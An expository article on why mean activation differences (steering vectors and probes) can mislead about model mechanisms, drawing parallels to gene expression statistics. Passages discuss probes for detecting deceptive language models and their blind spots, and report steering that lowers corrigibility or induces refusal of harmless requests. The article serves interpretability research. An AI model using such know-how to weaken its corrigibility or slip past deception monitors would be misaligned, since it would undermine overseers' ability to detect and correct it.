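# When mean activation differences between input classes mislead about mechanisms

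## What does a mean activation difference measure, and why compare it with gene expression analysis?

A mean activation difference is a vector that researchers use to look for a concept, such as honesty, inside a language model. They collect two classes of text, one that shows the concept and one that lacks it or shows its opposite. They run the model on both, average its activations (its internal numbers) over each class, and subtract one average from the other. They can use the resulting vector to detect the concept, or add it to the activations to push the model's behaviour toward the concept. Biologists similarly compare group averages when they look for genes whose activity differs between diseased and healthy tissue. These differences have often misled them about what happens inside cells, and several of their mistakes have close counterparts in work on language models.

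### The subtraction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, an introduction from a Stanford biology laboratory, describes activations as the intermediate numbers from which the model computes its output text. An activation is the vector of these numbers at one layer and one token position for one input. This vector typically has about four thousand entries in a model with seven billion parameters.

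Write $h$ for an activation. With $n_A$ inputs in class A and $n_B$ in class B, the mean difference (also called difference-in-means) is

$$d = \mu_A - \mu_B = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A} h_i - \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j \in B} h_j .$$

Two coordinates are enough to follow the arithmetic. Let class A hold three honest texts and class B three deceptive ones.

| Class | Activation | Dot product with *d* |
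|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | (3, 2) | 8 |
| A (honest) | (5, 3) | 13 |
| A (honest) | (4, 4) | 12 |
| B (deceptive) | (1, 2) | 4 |
| B (deceptive) | (2, 1) | 5 |
| B (deceptive) | (3, 3) | 9 |

Class A averages (4, 3) and class B averages (2, 2), so *d* is (2, 1). Suppose the texts come in matched pairs, the first honest text with the first deceptive one and so on. The differences within the pairs are (2, 0), (3, 2) and (1, 1). Their average is also (2, 1), although no single pair differs by exactly that amount. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that, in general, the average difference within equally weighted pairs equals the difference between the class averages.

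The subtraction picks up everything that differs on average, whatever the cause. A simple model from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) makes this explicit. It treats an activation as an amount $c$ of the intended concept along a direction $v_c$, plus an amount $u$ of some unwanted concept along $v_u$, plus noise. Averaging each class and subtracting gives

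$$d = (\bar c_A - \bar c_B)\,v_c + (\bar u_A - \bar u_B)\,v_u + \text{leftover noise}.$$

The researcher wants only the first term. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), the difference approximately isolates the target direction when the other components have similar means in the two groups. If the honest texts in the table are longer, and only length affects the second coordinate, then the 1 in (2, 1) comes from the difference in length.

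The leftover noise can also be large, and it makes *d* nonzero even when the classes do not differ. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and two classes of 100 are drawn from the same population. Each coordinate of *d* then has a standard deviation of √(2/100), about 0.14, and the whole vector has a length of about 9.

Researchers also have to decide what to subtract. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* separates a bipolar comparison, such as positive minus negative sentiment, from a unipolar one, such as positive sentiment minus its absence, and the two can give different vectors for what looks like one concept. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had no matched counterexamples for behaviours such as backtracking, so they subtracted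 the average over the full dataset. If the same activations enter both averages, and a share $p$ of them belongs to class A and the rest to class B, the overall mean is $p\mu_A + (1-p)\mu_B$. Subtracting it from $\mu_A$ leaves $(1-p)(\mu_A - \mu_B)$, which has the same direction as $\mu_A - \mu_B$ but is shorter.

### Reading, steering and removal

A probe is a direction, usually with a threshold, that researchers use to tell from an activation whether a concept is present. The score is the dot product in the last column of the table. A higher score is usually interpreted to mean that the input exhibits more of the concept, and *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) applies this interpretation to computer programs. If the threshold is 8.5, halfway between the average scores of the two classes, the probe classifies four of the six texts correctly. It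 labels the honest text that scores 8 as deceptive and the deceptive text that scores 9 as honest.

The AUROC measures a probe's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. In the table, the honest text scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is 0.89. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means nearly perfect separation with the sign reversed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tabulates single neurons, including two that are informative in opposite directions. One responds to the word "hot" and has an AUROC of 1.000, and the other responds to references to coldness and has an AUROC of 0.056.

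A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour as it runs: $h' = h + \beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength. With $\beta = 1$, the deceptive text at (1, 2) moves to (3, 3), and the average of class B moves to the average of class A. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the same unit vector to score activations and to steer, scaling each addition to the length of the activation it modifies.

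Removal takes out whatever part of an activation lies along *d*:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d .$$

In the example, both class averages become (−0.4, 0.8), and a probe along *d* outputs zero for every text. Other directions may still separate the classes, because the formula changes activations only along *d*.

### Where the recipe came from

Researchers developed the recipe in 2023. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an early version, Activation Addition, which took the difference between the activations of two prompts and added it at one token position. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) turned reading and controlling concepts such as honesty into a research programme. It mostly used the first principal component of paired differences, which is their main axis of variation, and listed the difference between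 class means as an alternative.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, averaged activations separately over simple true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in. Probes built from the mean difference classified statements about as well as probes fitted by an optimiser, and intervening along the mean difference had more effect on whether the model labelled statements true or false than intervening along the fitted probes' directions. Because earlier truth probes had failed on statements containing "not", Marks and Tegmark suspected that such probes find features that merely correlate with truth in the training data.

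Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave the method the form that many later researchers copied. Each of their pairs contained the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once in the letter of the opposite answer. They averaged the activation differences at the answer letter over many pairs, expecting the shared question to cancel other influences. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept changes to oneself, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector, which was meant to raise the average probability of the sycophantic answer, lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

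The best-known later case is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which subtracted average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones in 13 chat models. Adding this difference to the models' activations made the models refuse harmless requests.

Why average, when cleverer methods exist? Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, gave a reason. Let $D$ be the difference within a pair, and look for the one constant shift $v$ that carries negative activations as close as possible to their positive partners. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

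$$E\lVert D - v\rVert^2 = E\lVert D - E[D]\rVert^2 + \lVert E[D] - v\rVert^2 .$$

The choice of $v$ affects only the last part, which vanishes when $v$ is the mean difference. Im and Li also compared methods on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model, and the mean difference was the most accurate on all seven. For corrigibility it reached 90%, against 82% for a vector from a trained classifier and 68% for the first principal component of the differences. They add that the best shift on average need not be the best for any given example. Their theorem also concerns only the distance between two clouds of points, and doesn't establish which parts of that distance matter to later layers.

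The method is still standard in 2026. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, lists it as a common approach, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) builds its vectors from only 50 positive and 50 negative samples. In a larger study, *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 characters and averaged the activations over the responses for each role. They then subtracted the mean of these role averages from each model's average activation when it answered in its default character. They use the resulting axis to monitor how far a model drifts from that character during a conversation and to pull it back.

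In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions to get a vector for each emotion. Things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the readings, so the researchers found the main axes along which activations vary in emotionally neutral transcripts and projected those axes out of the emotion vectors. They say some confounds from the dataset probably remain. One direction per concept may also be too few. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and finds that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions.

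### Differential expression analysis

Cells copy the genes they use into RNA, and the amount of RNA from a gene indicates how strongly the cell expresses it. Sequencing machines read fragments of that RNA, and software assigns each read to a gene, producing a table of counts with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. Differential expression analysis uses statistics to find genes in this table whose measured activity differs between two groups of samples.

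Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *edgeR v4*, set out the model behind one popular software package. For gene $g$ in sample $i$, the expected count $\mu_{gi}$ follows

$$\log \mu_{gi} = x_i^{T}\beta_g + \log L_i ,$$

where $L_i$ is how deeply the machine sequenced the sample, $x_i$ records the sample's group and anything else the analyst wants to account for, such as the laboratory batch, and $\beta_g$ holds the effects for that gene. The effect of interest is the log fold change, the logarithm of the ratio between the gene's average levels in the two groups. A gene that averages 50 reads in healthy tissue and 200 in diseased tissue has a ratio of 4, or a log fold change of 2 in base 2.

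A ratio means little without a sense of how much the gene varies anyway, and the package models that as

$$\mathrm{var}(y_{gi}) = \sigma_g^2\,\mu_{gi} + \psi_g\,\mu_{gi}^2 .$$

The $\sigma_g^2$ term is technical variation, which would appear even if someone sequenced the same RNA twice. The $\psi_g$ term is biological variation, such as differences between patients. If $\sigma_g^2$ is 1 and $\psi_g$ is 0.04, the variance is 14 at an expected count of 10, and most of it is technical. At an expected count of 1,000, the variance is 41,000, and nearly all of it is biological. Estimating the biological term requires more patients, because more sequencing of the same sample doesn't reveal it.

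The software then tests each gene, and the analyst can rank the genes by strength of evidence. With 20,000 genes and a 5% error rate per test, about 1,000 would look different even if none were. Analysts therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the genes they report.

Newer instruments count RNA in thousands to millions of individual cells per experiment. According to *Differential Expression Analysis of Single-Cell RNA-Seq Data* (Das, Rai and Rai, 2022), analysts of such data mostly look for genes that mark cell types, whereas older studies compared cases with controls. The counts contain many zeros, and one gene can have several typical levels within a group. For instance, a gene that suppresses cancer may be highly active in some cells while its regulators keep its activity low in others, so the average falls at a level that few cells have.

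Biologists treat the ranked list as a set of leads. A gene near the top may drive the disease or respond to it. It may also rank high only because the diseased tissue contains a different mix of cells.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

| Gene expression study | Activation study |
|---|---|
| A cell | An input item |
| The donor who supplied the cells | The framing around the items |
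| A gene | A coordinate or a learned feature |
| Disease status | The concept label |
| The log fold change of one gene | One entry of the mean difference |

A framing is the wording that a researcher adds to a task to place it in one class, such as text announcing a test. Fifty arithmetic problems under the same announcement all share the peculiarities of its wording, much as fifty cells from one patient share the peculiarities of that patient.

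Learned features are the closest counterpart to genes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, and people can often name these features. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a method that takes the difference in mean activity for every feature, keeps the largest and smallest values, and sets the rest to zero. Another method scores features using their variances as well as their means. Both resemble the ways biologists choose genes from a ranked list.

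Statistics designed for gene expression counts don't carry over to activations, which are continuous and can be negative. A coordinate that averages −0.3 in one class and 0.2 in the other has no meaningful fold change, so researchers use the plain difference or divide it by the spread. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the discriminability index d′, which divides the difference between the class averages along the steering direction by the standard deviation within the classes. In the table of six texts, the scores average 11 and 6 and each class has a variance of 7, so d′ is 5/√7, or about 1.9.

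A deeper problem with the comparison is that a gene is a physical stretch of DNA, while the coordinates of the vector passed between layers are partly a matter of convention. In many architectures, an engineer could rotate these coordinates, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with the same outputs. (Individual neurons inside a layer are less arbitrary, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.) Such a rotation could completely change a ranking of coordinates, but the mean difference would rotate with everything else. This is one reason to follow Marks and Tegmark in looking for concepts in combinations of neurons. It is also why activation researchers usually keep the whole difference vector, whereas a biologist would assess each gene separately and discard most of them.

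The remaining difference between the two fields favours people who study models. Sequencing usually destroys a cell, so nobody can measure the same cell both healthy and diseased, but a researcher can give a model the same question twice with one token changed. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message about taking a painkiller, varied only the dose from safe to dangerous, and observed how the emotion readings changed. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) shows that researchers can do some matching even after collecting activations. It pairs each positive activation with the most similar negative one before subtracting, to cancel what the tokens themselves contribute. Interventions are also quick. Panickssery and colleagues computed a steering vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, and testing it takes only further runs of the model. Activation researchers can therefore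 often settle by experiment what biologists have to handle by statistical adjustment. The main thing worth borrowing from genomics is its discipline about groups, sources and replicates.

### From a difference to a mechanism

For any two finite samples, the class averages will differ along some direction. This difference alone doesn't show that the model uses that direction to represent or compute the concept. Researchers often infer the mechanism from the difference in a single sentence, but that inference can fail in several ways. Zou and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that reading methods give evidence only of a correlation between activations and a concept, and that a causal claim needs experiments that stimulate or suppress the activity.

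- A class may contain subgroups whose differences point in opposite directions and cancel in the average.
- The classes may contain the same subgroups in different proportions, which can produce a pooled difference that contradicts the one inside every subgroup.
- Some other property, such as length, topic or format, may differ between the classes along with the concept.
- A direction with the label "honesty" may follow something narrower, such as the presence of an instruction to lie.
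- A thousand items may share a handful of framings and so amount to only a handful of independent observations.
- A coordinate with a large natural scale can dominate the vector while having little influence on the output.
- The layers downstream may ignore the direction and compute the concept from another one that varies with it.
- Adding the vector may change behaviour by a route that the model never takes on ordinary inputs.

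## What happens when one class contains several different populations?

Suppose a researcher has matched pairs of texts whose activations differ by (3, 1) in half the pairs and by (−3, 1) in the other half. The first coordinate cancels, so the mean difference is (0, 1), which describes none of the pairs. Its length is 1, while the texts in each pair are √10 (about 3.2) apart. If the first coordinate carries the concept, with opposite signs in two topics, the mean difference misses the concept entirely. It keeps only what the two kinds of pair share, which could be just the format of the answer. Directions for truth run some risk of this, since part of the difference between true and false statements can flip sign when the statements contain "not".

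Averaging can also dilute a difference. If one tenth of the examples in a class shift by 10 along some direction and the rest don't shift, the average shift is 1, the same as if every example had shifted by 1. A large change in activations on a few inputs can therefore produce the same mean difference as a small change on all of them.

These cases differ in other summary statistics. The table gives approximate values when activations otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The t-statistic is the mean difference divided by an estimate of its standard error, here with 20 examples per class.

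| | All examples shift by 1 | One tenth shift by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 95th percentile of the shifted class | 2.6 | 10 |
| t-statistic, noise estimated from both classes | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| t-statistic, noise estimated from the unshifted class | 3.2 | 3.2 |

### What averages over cells hide

*Population Thinking and the Uniqueness of Biological Entities* describes a dispute among biologists over how genes respond to an inducer, a substance that switches them on. A higher dose raises the total output of a population of cells in proportion. This could be because every cell responds a little more, or because more cells switch from off to fully on. Measurements of the whole population fitted both explanations, so biologists couldn't choose between them until they learned to count molecules in individual cells.

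Cancellation can hide a change completely. Okada, Zheng and Cheng (2022), in *Mathematical model for the relationship between single-cell and bulk gene expression*, treat a tissue measurement as an average over two subsets of cells, plus measurement error:

$$Y = r\mu_+ + (1-r)\mu_- ,$$

where $r$ is the share of cells in the more active subset. Take expression levels of 2 and 1 and equal shares, so that the average is 1.5. Now let a disease raise expression by 0.2 in both subsets and cut the share of the more active one from 0.5 to 0.3. The new average is 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.7 × 1.2, which is again 1.5. The gene has become more active in every kind of cell, and a comparison of averages finds nothing.

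In *Beyond comparisons of means*, Vallejos, Richardson and Marioni (2016) tested a method for finding differences in the spread of gene expression. They compared 74 single mouse stem cells with 76 samples that another team had made by pooling RNA from thousands of such cells and splitting it into single-cell amounts. Pooling should preserve the averages and remove the variation between cells, so genes should vary more among the single cells. Of about 9,400 genes, slightly more than 2,000 did, and only about 60 varied more among the pooled samples. Ranking genes by differences in average would not be expected to pick out those 2,000.

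The best-known success of looking beyond averages came from cancer research. Tomlins and colleagues (2005), in *Recurrent fusion of TMPRSS2 and ETS transcription factor genes in prostate cancer*, searched for genes with extreme activity in only some tumours. Their method, cancer outlier profile analysis (COPA), works in three steps, which Wang, Taciroglu and colleagues (2012), in *mCOPA*, set out:

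1. Subtract each gene's median across all samples, so that its typical level becomes zero.
2. Divide by the gene's typical deviation, so that genes with different natural scales become comparable.
3. Rank the genes by their value at a high percentile, such as the 75th, 90th or 95th.

A mean would average the values from a few extreme tumours with those from the rest of the class, whereas a high percentile falls among the extreme values, as in the third row of the table. Two genes, ERG and ETV1, stood out. Tomlins and colleagues then found that in tumours with these extreme levels, a piece of a third gene, TMPRSS2, had fused to ERG or ETV1. Male hormones activate TMPRSS2, and experiments on cell lines suggested that its control region was driving the overexpression. ERG or ETV1 was rearranged in 23 of 29 prostate cancer samples.

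Williams, Yoshimoto and colleagues note that the two genes were outliers in different tumours. A single diagnosis therefore covered at least two molecular causes. According to *Gene Expression Differences in Prostate Cancers between Young and Old Men*, standard tests on averages had missed both genes.

Should activation researchers then replace means with outlier statistics? Emerson and Emerson (2011), in *The Importance of Statistical Theory in Outlier Detection*, give a reason for caution. They examined a successor to COPA, the outlier-sum statistic, which adds up the extreme values in the diseased group. They could not reproduce some of its published advantages, and found that it offered little over variants of the t-test even in ideal conditions. It also raised false alarms when both groups contained a few outliers unrelated to the disease. (Wang and colleagues' version of COPA guards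 against this by discarding any gene that is an outlier in the same direction in a normal sample.)

One variant that Emerson and Emerson tested estimates the noise from the healthy group alone. This helps because the shifted minority inflates the variance of its own class. In the last two rows of the table, that inflation lowers the ordinary t-statistic to 1.3, and taking the noise from the other class restores it to 3.2. So comparing means can detect a diluted difference but can't show that it is diluted, which is what matters for a claim about mechanism.

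### Steering on 36 behaviours

Contrastive activation addition, the paired-question method of Panickssery and colleagues, is well suited to studying these effects because it provides an activation difference for each pair. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) applied it to 36 multiple-choice datasets, each covering one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, they computed a vector from 250 pairs in Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. They measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the answer that shows the behaviour and for the other answer.

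Averaged over all datasets, steering widened this gap for each of seven ways of writing the training prompts, but it narrowed the gap on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. At 50%, the vector is as likely to push an answer away from the behaviour as toward it.

A forum post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes the same pattern for a vector meant to increase support for gun rights. The average rose smoothly with steering strength, but a significant fraction of examples went the other way. The post also describes a task in which a model must work out which of two named people receives something. A learned feature looked important across the whole dataset, but closer inspection showed it was involved only when the names came in one order.

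In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated what distinguishes behaviours that can be steered well. He used cosine similarity to measure how closely the individual activation differences in a dataset aligned with their mean. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Datasets with closer alignment had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

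The length of the mean difference reflects this agreement. Let $D$ again be the difference within a pair. Length is a convex function, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$\lVert E[D] \rVert \le E\lVert D \rVert ,$$

with equality only if all the differences point the same way. Braun divided the right side by the left. The ratio was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, the average cosine between a pair's difference and the mean is exactly one over this ratio, or 0.5 and 0.25 in these two cases. Even the good datasets are a long way from having one direction that every pair follows.

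A high ratio doesn't prove that a dataset contains subgroups. The ratio is √10 in the opening example, but it would also be √10 in a single population where every pair shares the shift (0, 1) and adds a component of length 3 in its own direction, at right angles to all the others. 4,096 dimensions leave plenty of room for this. Braun also found that the lengths of the differences form a single hump in every dataset. That doesn't rule out subgroups that cancel, because (3, 1) and (−3, 1) have equal lengths and would also produce a single hump. His results link disagreement to unreliable steering but don't show what the disagreement consists of.

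The answer letter probably contributes, because the answer that shows the behaviour is A in some pairs and B in others. Whatever distinguishes the two letters in the activations therefore enters the differences with opposite signs, like the 3 and −3 above. Here the researcher wants them to cancel, because the letters have nothing to do with the behaviour. Cancellation may not remove the whole problem, though. Braun reports that Tan and colleagues (2024) traced part of the unreliability to models' preferences for particular answer tokens, even with balanced training data.

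Across the seven prompt formats, closer agreement between the differences did not always come with more reliable steering. The differences agreed much better when Braun added instructions to show or avoid the behaviour and left out the answer letter. Vectors from only ten pairs then had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets, but steering did not become more reliable. Braun tested all the vectors on questions without instructions, which may have favoured the original format. The differences probably agreed better because the pairs in a dataset shared the same instructions, which would contribute much the same vector to every difference. Vectors from different formats had cosines with each other as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

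Separation along the mean difference also predicted successful steering. Braun measured separation with the discriminability index d′, and a higher d′ went with larger effects and fewer reversals. This makes sense if the class averages summarise their members well, since adding the vector moves one average exactly onto the other. All of this evidence comes from one 2023 model and multiple-choice questions, and Braun points out that the link is a correlation. A coherent internal representation of the behaviour could produce both the separation and the successful steering.

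### Sixteen kinds of deception

Some labels, such as deception, cover several behaviours. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 16 types of deception from an older taxonomy, including white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery. For each type, they had a language model write two instructions, one to deceive in that way and one to be honest. They put each instruction before the same factual statements, presented the statements to Gemma 2 9B as its own answers, and trained a probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true. They fitted the probes by logistic regression instead of subtracting means, but the same concern about relying on a single direction applies.

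They then scored the responses in ten other deception datasets with every probe and grouped the probes whose scores rose and fell together.

| Types of deception | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
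| Counterfeit (inventing sources) | no partner |

Probes for harmless behaviours such as joking and role play formed a separate group. Two probes with a correlation of 0.85 share about 72% of the variance in their scores, so the types in the first row are nearly interchangeable. At a correlation of 0.53, they share only 28%, so in this model a probe for overt lies is a poor substitute for a probe for partial truths, and vice versa.

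Detection also improved when the probe could differ between datasets. A probe trained on a generic pair of honest and deceptive instructions had an average AUROC of 0.69 over the ten datasets, and the best single probe averaged 0.72. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.80. The largest gain was on a dataset where models lie about known facts under pressure. The generic probe scored 0.37 there, worse than guessing, and the probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.70.

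The 0.80 figure is somewhat inflated, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probes after seeing the results. To check this, they chose the best probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again in 45% of cases, against about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each type, on which the matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types but ranked in the top three for only eight. Many probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery whatever their own type, which suggests a shared signal in addition to more specific ones.

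I would not assume that the four rows show how the model represents deception. Each type is based on a single pair of instructions, so the groups may partly reflect wording. Among 2,000 probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained with varied settings, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. Probes can also give correlated scores without having similar directions. If two components of the activations tend to rise together in the test data, probes that each measure one component will agree even if their directions are at right angles. The study gives good evidence that no single deception direction works for every purpose, but much weaker evidence about how many directions there are.

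### How to look for subgroups

The easiest check is to plot the projection of every example onto the mean difference, separately for each class. A difference that is diluted in the mean because only a few examples carry it appears as a small hump far from the rest of its class. *A statistical approach for identifying differential distributions in single-cell RNA-seq experiments* (Korthauer, Chu and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three patterns that are useful for reading such plots: a shift of the whole distribution, a change in how many cells are at each of several expression levels, and the appearance of a new level, which can indicate a cell type present in only one condition.

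This plot can miss cancellation completely. In the opening example, every pair moves by exactly 1 along (0, 1), so the projections look ideal even though most of each pair's difference is perpendicular to that direction. The cancellation is visible in the cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference, which is only 0.32 for every pair. Cosines between the differences of separate pairs help identify the cause. They cluster at 1 and −0.8 when there are two opposed subgroups, but are all near 0.1 when there is one population with a lot of individual scatter. Real data will be messier, but two clusters should still look different from one. These comparisons need genuine pairs, since shuffling the partners changes every individual difference but leaves the mean difference the same.

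Researchers can also compute a separate direction for each suspected subgroup, such as each topic, answer letter or type of deception, and test it on the others. Small subgroups give noisy directions, so two of them will differ somewhat even if the model treats them identically. A fair baseline is the cosine between directions from two random halves of the same subgroup. Braun's data give a rough idea of the numbers required: with 100 pairs, most of his vectors had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500. (A stable vector is no evidence of agreement, because the average of two opposed subgroups also settles down as the sample grows.)

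It is best to name the subgroups before looking at the results. The forum post recommends reporting an effect's variance along with its average, and warns against trying different explanations or removing awkward examples until the variance looks small.

### When the average is still worth using

The mean difference can still be useful for steering when the subgroups partly agree. Suppose half of the pairs differ by (3, 1) and half by (1, 3). The mean difference is (2, 2), and adding it to the negative examples removes 80% of the squared distance to their partners. In the opening example, adding the mean difference removes only 10%.

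Steering can succeed even when the vector explains little of each difference. With a ratio of 2 and differences of similar length, the mean removes only about a quarter of the squared distance. On Braun's six most steerable datasets, steering still shifted the model in the intended direction on 77% to 91% of the questions, depending on the prompt format. Presumably much of the difference between the two texts in a pair doesn't affect which answer the model chooses.

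Pooling can also make a shared signal stand out. For example, 16 types of deception might each have a common component and a specific component of equal length, with the specific components at right angles to each other. Averaging the 16 vectors then keeps the common component at full length and shrinks the specific part to a quarter of its length. The averaged vector may be the best one available to a developer who wants a model to be somewhat more honest overall.

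The rare type of deception that averaging dilutes may be the one a monitor most needs to catch. Natarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception they fear and match their probes to those, possibly running several at once.

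## Can the pooled difference contradict what holds inside each subgroup?

It can, if the two classes contain the same subgroups in different proportions. Suppose a researcher projects activations onto a candidate direction for deception and gets these averages.

| | Honest | Deceptive | Deceptive minus honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Long prompts | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| All prompts | 2.8 | 4.2 | +1.4 |

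Deceptive prompts score 1 lower than honest ones at both lengths. But 80% of the deceptive prompts are long, compared with 20% of the honest ones, and long prompts score higher in both classes. The honest average is therefore 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8, and the deceptive average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2. A researcher who computed only these two averages would conclude that deception raises the projection.

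A relationship can hold in every subgroup and have the opposite sign in the pooled data, which is called Simpson's paradox. It differs from cancellation inside a class, which can make an average misleading even when both classes have the same mix of subgroups. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) contains an extreme example built to test language models. Hours of study correlate with grades at 0.63 over all students, but at about −0.96 within each group of students. Models that saw examples from one group predicted grades in that group with a typical error of 0.2 to 0.25. When they were tested on a different group, the error rose to between 1.2 and 1.5, even though both groups had the same downward slope.

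A probe would have the same problem with the prompts in the table. If it labeled scores below 1.5 as deceptive, it would work on the short prompts but label nearly all the long ones honest. So knowing the correct sign within each subgroup isn't enough to classify prompts across subgroups.

### Splitting the difference into two parts

Let $p_{Ak}$ be the share of class A that belongs to subgroup $k$, and $\mu_{Ak}$ the average activation of that part of the class, with matching symbols for class B. Each class average is a weighted average over its subgroups, so

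$$d = \sum_k \left( p_{Ak}\,\mu_{Ak} - p_{Bk}\,\mu_{Bk} \right).$$

For any four numbers, $xy - zw = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+z)(y-w) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-z)(y+w)$. Applying this to each subgroup gives

$$d = \sum_k \bar p_k\,(\mu_{Ak} - \mu_{Bk}) + \sum_k (p_{Ak} - p_{Bk})\,\bar\mu_k ,$$

where a bar means the midpoint between the two classes. The first sum averages the differences inside the subgroups. The second is the composition effect, which is zero when the classes have the same mix.

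The deceptive prompts are class A. The midpoint share is 0.5 for each length, so the first sum is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1. In the second sum, long prompts contribute 0.6 × 5.5 = 3.3 and short prompts contribute −0.6 × 1.5 = −0.9, for a total of 2.4. The two sums add up to the pooled difference of +1.4.

A much smaller imbalance would hide the effect. Mean activation differs by 4 between long and short prompts, so each percentage point of difference in the share of long prompts adds 0.04 to the composition effect. At 25 points, for example 62.5% long against 37.5%, the composition effect exactly cancels the difference within the subgroups. Beyond that, the pooled difference reverses sign.

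Testing on new prompts doesn't expose the error if the mix of long and short prompts in each class stays the same. Suppose projections are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around each of the four averages. A probe that treats high projections as deceptive has an AUROC of 0.71 on all prompts together, but 0.24 on long prompts alone and 0.24 on short prompts alone.

For whole activation vectors, write $w$ for the difference inside the subgroups (assumed to be the same in each) and $c$ for the composition effect, so that $d = w + c$. A probe along $d$ ranks the classes backwards inside the subgroups only if $d \cdot w$ is negative, which requires

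$$c \cdot w < -\lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

A reversal therefore requires the composition effect to point strongly against the concept. If the length and deception directions are perpendicular, the sign stays right but the probe measures mostly length. For example, if $w$ has norm 1 and $c$ is perpendicular to it with norm 2.4, the cosine between $d$ and $w$ is only 0.38. This milder contamination is probably more common than a reversal, since unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular.

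### Truth and polarity

Subgroups can also disagree with one another, and statements with and without "not" are the best-studied case. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why truth probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane in models including Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. One direction in this plane separates true from false for many kinds of statement. Along the other direction, true statements fall on one side if they are affirmative and on the opposite side if they are negated. A classifier built on the general direction detected simple lies with 95% accuracy and more complex, realistic ones with 82%. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, later replicated the finding of a shared plane with a different method.

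In the simplest version of this picture, the average difference between true and false statements is $t_A = g + q$ for affirmative statements and $t_N = g - q$ for negated ones, where $g$ is the general part and $q$ is the part that changes sign with negation.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the flip in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using true and false versions of each fact in both affirmative and negated form. An axis fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements about new facts and 0.079 on negated ones. Reversing its sign on the negated statements would give 0.921, so the axis separates true from false negated statements well but ranks them in the wrong order. The general direction, proportional to $t_A + t_N$, reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415.

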